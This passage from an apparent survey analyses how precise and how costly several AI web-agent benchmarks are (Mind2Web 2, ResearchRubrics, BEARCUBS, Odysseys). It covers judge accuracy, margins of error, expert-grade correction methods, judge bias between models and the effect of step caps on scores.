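Gou and colleagues give partial credit only where a partly correct answer would be useful to the person asking. A white desk from another shop earns nothing if the request was for an IKEA one, but finding three suitable pieces out of five earns 0.6. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark, fails any criterion whose prerequisite failed, then gives partial credit equal to the unweighted share of criteria passed.

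The average tree has 50 nodes, 34 of them leaves, and the largest has 603. Each agent's partial completion is its average root score, and its success rate is the share of queries with a root score of exactly 1.

### A judge program for every query

Each tree becomes a Python program that grades answers to that one query. The program uses a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to extract names, prices and links from the answer, then to check each claim against the text and a screenshot of the cited page. To save money, it skips any check that an earlier failure has made irrelevant.

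Writing 130 such programs by hand would have taken too long, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted each one from its query and a set of instructions. The drafting system ran each program, fed any error messages back to the model, and had it review its own work against a checklist. In one round of human checking, people reviewed the rubric and the prompts. In another, annotators ran the program on answers from six randomly chosen agents and corrected serious mistakes, trying not to tailor the program to those answers.

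Gou and colleagues report that the finished judge programs were correct on 713 of 720 individual checks, or 99.03%. The checks covered two answers to each of 15 randomly chosen queries. The team had not used these answers to correct the programs, and it left out answers that failed completely. One person, who knew the queries but hadn't worked on the programs, repeated the checks and disagreed with the programs on 35. An experienced judge developer then reviewed the disagreements with that person and attributed 27 to human error. In another, two cited sources gave different years. The other seven were real mistakes by the programs, four of them because the automatic page capture had missed evidence in a collapsed section of a web page.

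The 95% Wilson interval is 98.0% to 99.5% if the checks are treated as independent. But they come from only 30 answers, and one badly written program could cause several errors at once, so the real uncertainty is larger. The procedure also slightly favours the judge, because nobody re-examined the 685 checks on which the person and the program agreed, and a developer of the judges helped settle the disagreements. Before the disagreements were settled, agreement was 95.1%.

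Accuracy of 99% per check also doesn't mean that 99% of the answers get the right grade. With 34 independent checks, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9903³⁴, or about 72%. Many errors wouldn't change the grade, since an answer that fails five checks still fails if one of those verdicts is wrong. But a single wrong rejection makes a fully correct answer fail. The number of wrong final grades among the 30 answers would have been more useful for judging the success rates.

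Still, the programs probably justified some of the labour. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose judges on answers to 52 queries adapted from Mind2Web 2. Thirteen models without tools scored between 63 and 82 on F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a judge accepts wrong items or rejects right ones. With search tools, two of the models improved, one from 68 to 76 and the other from 63 to 82. These scores can't be compared directly with the 99%, which is the share of checks that were correct, but they suggest that a general judge would have made many more mistakes.

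### Ten systems and seven people

The team published ten queries for development and kept 120 as the test set. It ran each of ten systems three times on every test query between April and June 2025, for a total of 3,600 answers. Nine of the systems had to be used through their websites, so people collected those answers by hand. Each extra test query would therefore have required 7.7 hours of preparation and 27 more answers collected by hand.

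For comparison, seven people attempted a random sample of 30 test queries, with three different people attempting each query. They visited an average of 110 pages per query.

| System | Partial completion | Success rate | Solved at least once in three attempts | Minutes per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 54% | 28% | 40% | 8.4 |
| Grok DeeperSearch | 52% | 27% | 40% | 5.7 |
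| Gemini Deep Research | 45% | 18% | 30% | 7.4 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42% | 15% | 26% | 5.7 |
| Grok DeepSearch | 40% | 18% | 36% | 2.6 |
| Claude Research | 32% | 10% | 19% | 7.4 |
| Perplexity Pro Search | 28% | 8% | 12% | under 1 |
| Hugging Face Open Deep Research | 26% | 11% | 18% | 13.7 |
| OpenAI Operator | 26% | 10% | 17% | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT Search | 26% | 6% | 11% | under 1 |
| People (30 queries) | 79% | 54% | 83% | 18.4 |

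Gou and colleagues report each score with its standard deviation across the three runs, such as 28% ± 4 for OpenAI Deep Research. The standard deviation measures run-to-run noise, not sampling error. For a single run on 120 queries, the 95% margin for sampling error at a score of 28% is ±8.0 points.

Averaging three runs reduces the margin of error slightly. OpenAI Deep Research solved 40% of the queries at least once and 28% in an average run, so it succeeded in about 70% of its attempts at the queries it ever solved. The margin is therefore between ±6.2 and ±7.2 points, depending on how those successes were spread across the queries. By Wang's rule of thumb for agents on the same queries, its ten-point lead over Gemini is probably real, but its one-point lead over Grok DeeperSearch is well within the margin.

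An agent may score low partly because Mind2Web 2 requires sources. Where a grader can reasonably expect a link, the check on that link is critical, so a correct fact with a bad link earns nothing. Operator often found the right page but misreported its address. On a query about fellowships, its link differed from the correct one by a few words. Someone who mainly cares whether the facts are right would rate Operator higher than its score in this table.

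### How firm is "50–70% of human performance"?

According to the abstract, the best system reached 50–70% of human performance. This range combines the ratios for two measures, which are 28/54, or 52%, for success rate and 54/79, or 68%, for partial completion. It is not an uncertainty interval, since neither ratio accounts for sampling error. Both ratios compare a system score from 120 queries with a human score from 30.

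The human score is the weaker half. By the same reasoning as before, its 95% margin on the success rate is between ±9 and ±14 points. For a ratio of two scores, A for the agent and H for the humans, the relative errors combine:

relative SE of A/H ≈ √((SE(A)/A)² + (SE(H)/H)²)

With the larger possible errors, both terms are about 13%, which gives 19% for the ratio and a 95% interval around 52% that runs from about 36% to 75%. With the smaller errors, the interval runs from 39% to 69%. For partial completion, the widest interval around 68% is 53% to 88%. These intervals are approximate and treat the two scores as independent, although 30 queries are in both samples. If people and agents find the same queries hard, accounting for the overlap would make the intervals slightly narrower.

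People clearly did better than the best system of mid-2025, since the 26-point gap in success rates has a margin of no more than about ±16 points. It is unclear whether the system was at half or three quarters of the human level. The seven people tested had first passed two trial queries, so they may not be typical, and adding more queries would not make the sample more representative.

Mind2Web 2 limited its human study to 30 queries to reduce the workload. At 18.4 minutes per attempt, three attempts at each of the other 90 test queries would have taken about 83 hours, or about a twelfth of the 1,000 hours already spent building the benchmark. Including those queries would have halved the sampling error on the human score.

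### Realism against number

OpenAI's BrowseComp instead uses 1,266 questions, each with one short, fixed answer that is quick to check but may take hundreds of pages to find. At a score of 50%, its margin of error is ±2.8 points, compared with ±8.9 for the 120 test queries of Mind2Web 2. At Mind2Web 2's average of 7.7 hours per query, preparing 1,266 queries would take about 9,700 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work for one person. Grading them would also take more work, since one run through the Mind2Web 2 test set already involves up to about 4,100 separate checks, over three times the number of answers to be matched in a full run of BrowseComp.

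Gou and colleagues object that such questions differ systematically from what users ask. People often want a set of options that currently meet their requirements, and seldom want a single obscure string. Their results give some evidence that this difference matters. They marked 57 queries as explicitly time-varying, such as those that depend on current prices. Most systems did worse on these than on the rest, whereas Operator and the human participants did about as well or better. A benchmark of fixed answers can't reveal that weakness. The evidence on human performance is limited, however, because a random 30 queries would include only about 13 time-varying ones.

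Mind2Web 2 also gives up some realism to make grading possible. It leaves out subjective requests, videos, websites in other languages, and answers that change within minutes. Its queries avoid words like "cheapest" and "list all" unless a fixed source could settle the answer, although people commonly search for the cheapest option. The people who judged whether queries were realistic were mostly from computer science. *DRACO* (2026) addresses this last problem by sampling from tens of millions of requests to Perplexity's research product, then filtering and rewriting them. Its queries are therefore much more likely to represent real demand, but they come only from one company's customers, and that company's own system ranked first on the benchmark.

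Gou and colleagues defend the small number of queries by pointing out that each one contains dozens to hundreds of checks, which they say gives the benchmark "sufficient differentiation power". The checks don't make the success rate more precise, because each query still gives only one result. They do make partial completion more precise, but by less than their number implies, because checks on the same answer tend to pass or fail together, and the gates strengthen that tendency. Treating all 4,100 or so checks as independent would give OpenAI Deep Research a margin of ±1.5 points. But 28% of its answers scored 1, so the others must have averaged 0.36. Even if each of those had scored exactly 0.36, the margin for a single run would be ±5.1 points, and it could be as high as ±8.9. The better argument for partial completion is that it shows larger differences between systems. Gemini leads Operator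 by 19 points on partial completion and by only 8 on success rate.

Another objection is that 130 queries leave few in each subject. They cover six broad domains and 24 sub-domains, an average of 5.4 queries per sub-domain. In Gou and colleagues' first version, travel and transport made up 7% of the set, or about nine queries. An agent that failed all nine could still have a true success rate of up to 28% on such queries, so nine are too few for choosing a travel assistant. For the overall score, though, the spread is an advantage because it keeps the queries more independent. Gou and colleagues report no scores by domain, so the objection doesn't apply to their own use of the benchmark.

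*CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to produce many long tasks by automating the work. A browser agent catalogues 108 websites, and a language model combines their functions into tasks and writes the grading programs. Eight people reviewed 600 proposals and passed 512, and a second review of the finished tasks left 420. With 420 tasks, the margin at a score of 50% falls to ±4.8 points. Xu and colleagues correctly argue that the cost of hand-written grading scripts grows in step with the number of queries, and that Mind2Web 2 grades only the final answer. They are wrong to describe its judging as holistic, since it uses trees of 50 nodes. Their method can't guarantee that anybody would ask for these tasks, because a reviewer finding a machine-written request plausible is weaker evidence of demand than a person needing the answer.

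### Keeping the queries alive

Mind2Web 2 is less fragile than benchmarks that tie each task to one website, since an agent may use any source that supports its answer. The grading software saves a copy of every cited page when it processes the answers, so a later price change doesn't make a correct answer wrong. Some sites block the software, so a person has to open those pages.

The queries themselves still go out of date. In October 2025, four months after release, the Ohio State research group behind the benchmark replaced fixed dates with relative ones in several queries (changelog, OSU NLP Group's *Mind2Web 2* page, 2025). A query about the past year doesn't expire the way a query about 2024 does. But the facts needed to answer it change, and it may become easier or harder, which weakens paired comparisons between agents tested a year apart. The scores in the table above predate this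 revision and are for the products of mid-2025.

On the same day the team released the judge programs for all 120 test queries. It had originally kept them private so that developers couldn't train their systems against them. OSU NLP Group says it made the change for accessibility and wider adoption. Outsiders can now grade their own agents, and the group also offers in its *Mind2Web 2 Overview* to grade submitted answers at its own expense. However, a high score from a newer system may partly reflect training on the rubrics.

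Gou and colleagues have promised to review the queries periodically and replace any that website changes have spoiled. Assuming a tenth need replacing each year, this would take about 100 hours a year at the original pace. Shi and colleagues avoided most of this work in their 52 adapted queries by removing or rewriting the time-sensitive ones, including those on shopping and travel, where links and prices change quickly. The IKEA query is the kind they removed or rewrote.

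## ResearchRubrics and BEARCUBS: how much expert grading is enough

In Mind2Web 2, people wrote the queries and a language model drafted the grading programs. Two other benchmarks of about the same size rely more on people. ResearchRubrics uses grading criteria written entirely by people, and BEARCUBS had every agent's attempt run and graded by hand.

### 28 hours for each query

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 101 queries that ask for research reports, on subjects from business plans to history, and 2,593 criteria for grading the answers. One person drafted each query and its criteria, a second sent comments back until both agreed, and a third reviewed the result independently. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, meaning people with a strong technical background who are good at designing tasks, not specialists in each subject. The work took over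 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per query and a little over an hour per criterion.

Other teams report similar figures. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting spent 10 to 20 hours on each of 80 tasks, writing the request and its criteria and grading three models' answers. Wang and colleagues say such benchmarks tend to be small because each task takes so long and qualified people are hard to recruit. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) took more than 4,500 hours for 203 everyday and professional research tasks.

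| Benchmark | Queries | Criteria per query | Hours per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web 2 | 130 | 34 | 7.7 |
| ProfBench | 80 | 31 | 10 to 20 |
| LifeSearch | 203 | 20 | 22 |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 26 | 28 |

ResearchRubrics defends its benchmark as detailed enough to show which kinds of requirement an agent misses. That argument would apply equally to a benchmark with 60 or 200 queries instead of 101.

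Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5, with negative weights for mistakes. A judge model marks each criterion as satisfied fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The score is the weighted sum divided by the total of the positive weights. Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI Deep Research 66.4% and Perplexity Deep Research 56.6%. If scores on individual queries have a standard deviation of 22 points, the 95% margin of error on each system's score is ±4.3 points, so the 1.3-point difference between the top two could easily be due to chance.

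Nine people also graded all 303 answers, and three judge models were checked against their grades. With only two verdicts, met or not met, the judges' macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the verdicts) was 0.72–0.76. Adding "partially satisfied" lowered it to 0.53–0.57. Some of that drop is inevitable, because three verdicts leave more ways to disagree. But partial credit added little, since the three agents ranked the same with or without it.

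Judges have improved since then. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on criteria from ResearchRubrics and two similar benchmarks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often a judge recognises a satisfied criterion and how often it recognises an unsatisfied one. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.7%, about the same as the human graders' 94.5%. However, Peng and colleagues had first removed criteria that were subjective or impossible to check. On 402 criteria from LifeSearch, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts' final verdict only 84% of the time. The experts had initially disagreed with each other on 65 of those criteria. A judge's published accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a new set of criteria.

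Expert grading is slow even when the criteria are clear. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours to label 2,458 items twice and settle the disagreements, or about six minutes per judgement. At that pace, one person would need over two and a half hours to grade a ResearchRubrics report. The actual time would probably be shorter, because the grader would read the report only once.

### Short answers, graded by hand

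*BEARCUBS* (Song, Thai and colleagues, 2025) describes its set of 111 questions as "small but mighty". Each question has one short answer that has to be found on the live web. About half can be answered by reading text, and the rest require images, video, audio or interaction. One question asks what colour of circle appears on a music website when the background is pink and the user presses the C key.

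The authors wrote 65 of the BEARCUBS questions and paid freelancers $4 for each of the others, rejecting about 42% of the freelancers' submissions. At least two authors checked every question. The authors also dropped 13 questions that agents could answer without the intended skill. In one case, OpenAI Deep Research answered a question about a video by reading a forum comment.

The agents had no programming interface at the time, so the authors pasted each question into each agent's website and recorded the screen. With six agents and nearly five minutes per attempt, the runs took roughly 55 hours in total. A response counted as correct only if it gave the right answer without hedging.

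In early 2025, OpenAI Deep Research answered 36.0% of BEARCUBS questions correctly, and OpenAI's Operator and Google Deep Research each answered 23.4%. People who had not seen the questions before answered 84.7% correctly, in an average of 4 minutes and 46 seconds per question, and their lead over the agents is far too large to be sampling error. OpenAI Deep Research's lead over Operator is less certain. It solved 14 more questions, which is significant under McNemar's test only if both agents solved at least 12 of the same questions. Their successes would overlap on about 12 questions even if they were unrelated within each half of the benchmark, so the lead is probably real.

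Song and colleagues argue that 111 questions are enough because other well-known tests are smaller, good questions are hard to write, and answers are hard to guess, which should keep scores stable. As evidence of stability, they ran DeepSeek R1 four times and found a standard deviation of less than one point. But this measures only run-to-run noise, and DeepSeek R1 answers only about six questions correctly, so its score has little room to vary. For Operator, the 95% margin from sampling error is ±7.9 points. The variety of the questions is a better argument, because they involve 108 different websites and so are closer to being independent.

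Hand grading was mostly unnecessary for the scores. An automatic grader built on GPT-4o matched 98.7% of the authors' right-or-wrong verdicts and cost about $0.80 for all 111 answers. The authors' time was better spent reading the agents' records. Of Deep Research's 40 correct answers, 15 came from an unreliable or unintended source or from no source, which a grader given only the final answer can't detect.

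Song and colleagues plan to keep the benchmark current by replacing questions when a web page changes or an answer appears online in text. They publish the questions and ask developers to release their agents' records, because testing every new agent themselves would cost too much.

### Correcting a judge with 40 expert grades

Experts can't grade everything, but a few of their grades can show how far a judge is off. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse a method for this called prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. A judge grades all N attempts, and experts grade a random m of them. Then

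estimate = judge's mean on all N + mean of (expert − judge) on the m

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. Writing E for an expert's grade, J for the judge's and V for variance, the variance of the estimate is

V(E)/N + V(E − J) × (1/m − 1/N)

The first part is the sampling error that would remain if experts graded every attempt. The second is the sampling error added by having them grade only m attempts, and it shrinks as the judge makes fewer mistakes.

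Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of 200 queries and the judge passes 120, or 60%. Experts grade 40 of the attempts, chosen at random:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 20 | 5 |
| Judge fails | 1 | 14 |

The judge passed five attempts it should have failed and failed one it should have passed. The mean difference is (1 − 5)/40, or −10 points, and the corrected score is 50%. The differences have a variance of 6/40 − 0.10² = 0.14, and V(E) is about 0.25. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.25/200 + 0.14 × (1/40 − 1/200) = 0.00405, which gives a standard error of 6.4 points.

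| Grades used | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge on 200 | 60% | ±6.8, ignoring bias |
| Experts on 40 | 52.5% | ±15.5 |
| Judge on 200, corrected with 40 expert grades | 50% | ±12.5 |
| Experts on 200, if they passed half | 50% | ±6.9 |

Chen and colleagues average the judge's grades only over the attempts that experts didn't grade, which gives a slightly wider margin here (±13.9). They also describe a tuned version, PPI++, that relies less on a weak judge. For pass-or-fail grades, PPI++ amounts to applying the experts' correction rates to all of the judge's grades. The experts confirmed 20 of the 25 passes they checked and overturned 1 of the 15 failures. Applying those rates to all 120 passes and 80 failures gives 101.3 successes, or 50.7%, with a margin of ±11.9.

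How much labour this saves depends mainly on the judge. The next table uses the same 200 attempts and 50% agent score. The last column shows how many expert grades are needed for a margin of ±8.3 points, a fifth wider than if experts graded every attempt.

| Judge agrees with experts | Margin with 40 expert grades | Expert grades alone for the same margin | Expert grades needed for ±8.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
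| 85% | ±12.5 | 62 | 112 |
| 95% | ±9.3 | 111 | 63 |
| 99% | ±7.5 | 172 | 17 |

The last row is hard to rely on, because 17 grades usually wouldn't include any judge errors. Even 40 grades without a disagreement are compatible with an error rate of about 7%.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can cut the number of expert grades by more than half. The 95% judge in the table exceeds that limit because it is much more accurate than an agent that succeeds half the time. A judge can plausibly be that accurate when it has written criteria to check, since checking a report is often easier than producing it. In the paper's experiments, though, the savings were even smaller than the theoretical limit.

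The correction also doesn't justify writing more queries if the judge is mediocre. At the invented prices in the first budget example ($300 to author a query, $3 to run an attempt, $2 for the judge and $50 for an expert), testing an agent on 62 queries with expert grades alone costs $3,286. Running 200 queries and correcting the judge with 40 expert grades costs $3,000 for the same margin. That saves $286 per agent, but the 138 extra queries cost $41,400 to write, so recovering the money would take about 145 agents. With the 95% judge, it would take about ten. If the 200 queries already exist, the method saves money from the first agent.

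The correction may not help on very hard queries. The simple version improves on expert grades alone only if V(E − J) is smaller than V(E). For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, V(E) is only 0.0475, so a judge that is wrong on 5% of attempts eliminates the advantage. The experts must also grade a random sample of attempts. If they check only those the judge passed, they will find its false passes but miss its false failures.

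### When the judge treats agents differently

A judge that raises every agent's score by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Wang and colleagues compared judge and expert grades for three models' answers in ProfBench. The table shows how many percentage points each judge added to or subtracted from a model's score.

| Judge | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 |
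| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | −0.5 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 |

GPT-4.1's generous scoring would hardly change a ranking. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gives o3, from the same company, an advantage of about five points. *ProfBench* and *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describe favouritism towards related models as a known problem, but the bias can also go the other way, as it does with GPT-4.1-nano.

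Reusing one agent's expert grades to correct another doesn't fix this. The simple correction would add the same number to both scores, so the gap between them wouldn't change. Other corrections can make the gap less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions. One was 4.8 points better, but the judge scored it 12.7 points worse. A correction that estimated the judge's error rates from one model and applied them to both put the better model 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model with its own expert grades restored the right order but overestimated the lead at 14.9 points.

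This was an extreme case. Fiedler measures a judge by the share of right answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. For one of the two models, the judge scored only 0.09. The best judge in Peng and colleagues' test of research reports would score about 0.89, and its errors would matter much less. Still, experts must grade some answers from each agent to show whether a judge treats agents differently. LifeSearch's check on 20 reports, one per task, is too small to show this for 12 agents.

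Comparing two agents also takes more expert grades than measuring one. Suppose experts grade the same 40 queries for both agents, and the judge is right 85% of the time, with its errors on one agent's answers unrelated to its errors on the other's. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the corrected gap between the agents has a margin of about ±16 points. Expert grades alone on those 40 queries would give about the same margin, so the judge's other 320 grades add essentially nothing. With the judge that is right 95% of the time, the margin falls to about ±11 points.

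A benchmark that depends on expert grades therefore needs new grades for every new agent. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions that relies on human evaluators, points out that getting them becomes harder over time, as the organisation loses access to the original experts. Replacement experts may also grade differently, which would make new agents' scores harder to compare with old ones.

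### Longer rubrics or more queries

One objection to ResearchRubrics is that, at 28 hours per query, the budget covers too few queries. At Mind2Web 2's pace, the same 2,800 hours would have produced about 360 queries. To estimate the effect on precision, suppose each query takes five hours plus 0.9 hours per criterion, which roughly matches the ResearchRubrics total. Suppose also that an agent meets 60% of criteria on average, that its true rate varies between queries with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that criteria within a query otherwise pass or fail independently.

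| Criteria per query | Queries for 2,800 hours | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | ±4.4 |
| 5 | 295 | ±3.2 |
| 10 | 200 | ±3.4 |
| 26 | 99 | ±4.3 |

On these assumptions the objection is right, but the gain is only about a point. The gain would be larger if criteria tended to fail together, as they often do. Doubling the number of queries would also improve coverage, which may matter more than the narrower margin.

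However, the criteria define what a good answer is, so a shorter list may define something else. Sharma and colleagues found that 45% to 50% of failures involved either unstated requirements or combining information from several sources. A quick rubric would probably omit such criteria, so reports would score higher than they deserve.

Careful wording also helps the judge. Adding short examples to the criteria raised its macro-F1 by one to three points, whereas having a language model expand them lowered it by about 20 points. A team could therefore write fewer criteria and spend more time on each. The ones to keep are those Sharma and colleagues call mandatory, meaning that an answer that fails them is inadequate. Judges and people also disagreed less often on these. The drawback is that the benchmark would be less able to tell an excellent report from an acceptable one.

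Shorter rubrics also reduce expert grading time. At six minutes per judgement, grading 40 reports takes about 105 hours with 26 criteria per report and about 40 hours with ten.

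## Odysseys: 200 queries on the live web

Expert labour limited the size of ResearchRubrics and BEARCUBS. *Odysseys*, the source of the knee-surgeon query, uses one language model to write most of its queries and another to grade the attempts. Its budget therefore depends more on how long the attempts run than on expert labour. The 100-step cap on attempts affects the scores far more than the number of queries does.

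### From browsing histories to queries

Jang and colleagues recruited 248 people in the US and UK through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. A desktop program split each person's Chrome history into "journeys", or groups of related page visits, and the participants described what they had been trying to do. This produced 2,380 journeys. A language model classified 71.8% of the descriptions as inaccurate, sometimes because a person had described a broad aim, such as finding a good laptop, when the history showed a single product page. The team corrected descriptions, removed journeys that were infeasible, low-quality or required a login, and kept 696.

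Most of the 696 were short visits to one site. GPT-5.4 joined related journeys into longer workflows, which became 90 queries after review. Jang and colleagues wrote another 30 from their own needs. An earlier draft of the paper described these 120 queries. The team then added 80 hard ones. For these, GPT-5.4 tried to expand each of the 2,380 journeys into several hours of work. For example, a quick check on whether Marriott had rentals in Taiwan could become a comparison of all the hotel options for a trip there. People chose the 80 from the 567 candidates this produced.

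| Difficulty | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45 | 45 |
| Medium | 46 | 46 |
| Hard | 29 (24%) | 109 (55%) |

The total of 200 seems to reflect how many queries survived review more than any target for precision. The change in the mix of difficulty matters more than the increase in number. Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 52.9% of the queries in the draft and 44.5% in the final version. The grading or the attempts must also have changed, because in the final results it solved 77 of the 91 easy and medium queries, more than the 64 or so it had solved in the whole draft. If those 91 queries stayed the same, its final score on the original 120 was between 64% and 74%, depending on how many of its 12 hard successes were among the 120. The 80 additions therefore lowered its score by 20 to 30 points.

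Nobody knows what share of real long web work is hard in this sense, so neither mix can be called correct. The participants' interests were real, but GPT-5.4 turned short lookups into long research tasks. The queries are also not fully independent, since one journey can appear in up to three of them.

### The step cap

A 100-step attempt by Opus 4.6 costs about $2.50 and takes about 30 minutes, so running all 200 queries costs up to $500 and takes up to 100 machine-hours. The actual figures are somewhat lower because the agent averaged 81 steps. Grading adds 1,225 calls to a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one for each criterion. Each call includes every screenshot from the attempt, so at one screenshot per step, the judge processes roughly 100,000 images.

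The reported 39% of queries on which Opus 4.6 hit the cap already appears in the 120-query draft, so it probably describes the smaller set. A second test shows that the share in the full set must be higher. Jang and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 again with a cap of 200 steps, and its success rate rose from 44.5% at step 100 to 59.5% at step 150 and 76.5% at step 200. The 64 attempts that succeeded only after step 100 were still running at that step, as were another 19 that reached step 200 without success, so the share was at least 83 of 200, or 41.5%.

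The 32-point rise is more than four times the margin of error for 200 queries (±6.9). It also contradicts the project website, where Jang and colleagues write that success rates taper off after about 80 steps as models approach a "practical ceiling". Some models do taper off. On 76 hard queries, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B solved one by step 100 and no others by step 200, while Opus 4.6 rose from about 10% to 64.5% between those steps. The lower cap therefore makes the gap between the two models look much smaller.

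Doubling the 100-step cap would add up to $500 to a full evaluation if cost grew in proportion to length, and more if the scaffold resends its whole history at each step. Spending that $500 on 200 extra queries instead would narrow the margin from ±6.9 to ±4.9, but someone would have to write them. Longer attempts are the better use of the money for finding out what an agent can eventually do. Jang and colleagues point out that half an hour is already far longer than most people would wait, which is a reason to keep the cap. But the score then measures what an agent finishes within 100 steps, and it should be labeled that way.

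Even this label is ambiguous, because a step can be one click or a whole program. Lu, Xu and colleagues, in *Webwright*, gave GPT-5.4 a terminal in which it writes code to control the browser. With the same 100-step cap, its score rose from 33.5% to 60.1%. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CUAWright*, report still higher scores for a later terminal scaffold:

| Model and scaffold | Easy (45) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) | All 200 |
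|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, screenshots and clicks | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.4, CUAWright | 95.6% | 78.3% | 69.7% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5, CUAWright | 93.3% | 89.1% | 85.3% | 88.0% |

The 88.0% result dates from October 2026. A month earlier, the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) reported 66.3% for UI-Venus-2-27B, a model that works through the screen. The step cap probably doesn't explain all of GPT-5.4's 44-point improvement, since code is likely to help in other ways too. But "100 steps" lets a terminal agent do much more than an agent that clicks. A limit on money or time would be easier to compare across scaffolds.

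### Which gaps the queries can resolve

In the original results, Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 11 points, 44.5% to 33.5%. If the two agents had faced separate samples, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.445 × 0.555/200 + 0.335 × 0.665/200) = 4.8 points

which gives a 95% interval from 1.5 to 20.5 points. They faced the same queries, so the true interval is narrower, and the results by difficulty show by how much. Opus 4.6 solved 44 easy, 33 medium and 12 hard queries, and GPT-5.4 solved 36, 27 and 4. With these counts the agents can have disagreed on at most 58 queries. Even then, McNemar's test gives (22 − 1)²/58 = 7.6, well above the threshold of 3.84, and the margin on the gap is ±7.3. So 200 queries are enough for this pair, although the worst case would no longer be significant after a correction for all 28 pairs among the eight agents.

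Two hundred queries aren't enough to separate GPT-5.4 (33.5%) from Claude Sonnet 4.6 (31.0%). The gap is five queries, or 2.5 points, and the margin of error is ±9.2 points if the two agents' results are treated as separate samples and about ±6.5 if they are paired by query. A five-query lead can't be significant at the 5% level on a benchmark of any size, because even if the agents disagreed on only those five queries, chance alone would give all five to the same agent 6.25% of the time.

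The difficulty groups are harder to interpret. On the 109 hard queries, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 12 (11.0%) and GPT-5.4 on 4 (3.7%). This difference is not quite significant by Fisher's exact test: if the 16 successes fell at random across the two agents' attempts, they would split at least this unevenly 6.6% of the time. The normal formula for separate samples gives an interval for the difference of 0.5 to 14.2 points, which excludes zero, but that formula is unreliable with so few successes.

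Pairing could settle the matter, but only with results for each query. The answer depends on how many hard queries both agents solved:

| Solved by both | Only Opus 4.6 | Only GPT-5.4 | Chance of so uneven a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 11 | 3 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.8% |

The lead is significant if Opus 4.6 solved at least two of the four queries that GPT-5.4 solved. On the 46 medium queries, Opus 4.6 leads 33 to 27, which is significant only if it solved every query that GPT-5.4 did.

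A large group of queries can also separate few agents. Apart from Opus 4.6, no agent solved more than five hard queries. Qwen3.5-9B solved five, GPT-5.4 four and Sonnet 4.6 two. The hard queries make up more than half the benchmark but barely helped rank those seven agents. They became useful once agents could solve many of them. In CUAWright, GPT-5.5 solved 21 more queries than GPT-5.4 overall, with 17 more in the hard group and one fewer in the easy group.

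### Do 1,225 criteria make the sample larger?

The 200 queries have 1,225 criteria in total, about 6.1 each. Jang and colleagues report both the average share of criteria met and the share of queries fully solved. The average carries less information than 1,225 independent observations would, because criteria within a query tend to pass or fail together. For instance, an agent that never opens a required spreadsheet will fail every criterion about its contents.

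The correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if two criteria of the same query are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With N queries and m criteria each, the average is about as precise as it would be with this many independent criteria:

effective size = Nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For ρ = 0.5, this is 1,225/(1 + 5.1 × 0.5), or about 345. The table shows the results for other values of ρ, with the 95% margin for Opus 4.6, which met 68.9% of criteria on average.

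| Correlation within queries | Effective size | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,225 | ±2.6 |
| 0.2 | 605 | ±3.7 |
| 0.5 | 345 | ±4.9 |
| 0.8 | 240 | ±5.9 |
| 1 | 200 | ±6.4 |

A correlation near 0.5 between a query's criteria fits the published scores. Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of criteria. If criteria were unrelated, it would meet all six on a typical query only 11% of the time (0.689⁶), but it did so on 44.5% of queries. A simple model in which the chance of meeting a criterion varies from one attempt to the next reproduces that figure with a correlation of about 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for GPT-5.4 and 0.4 for GPT-5.4 Mini, so the effective size is roughly between 300 and 400.

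Longer rubrics would add little. As the number of criteria per query, m, grows, the effective size approaches N/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 it cannot exceed 400 for 200 queries. The gain also applies only to the average score, not to the success rate.

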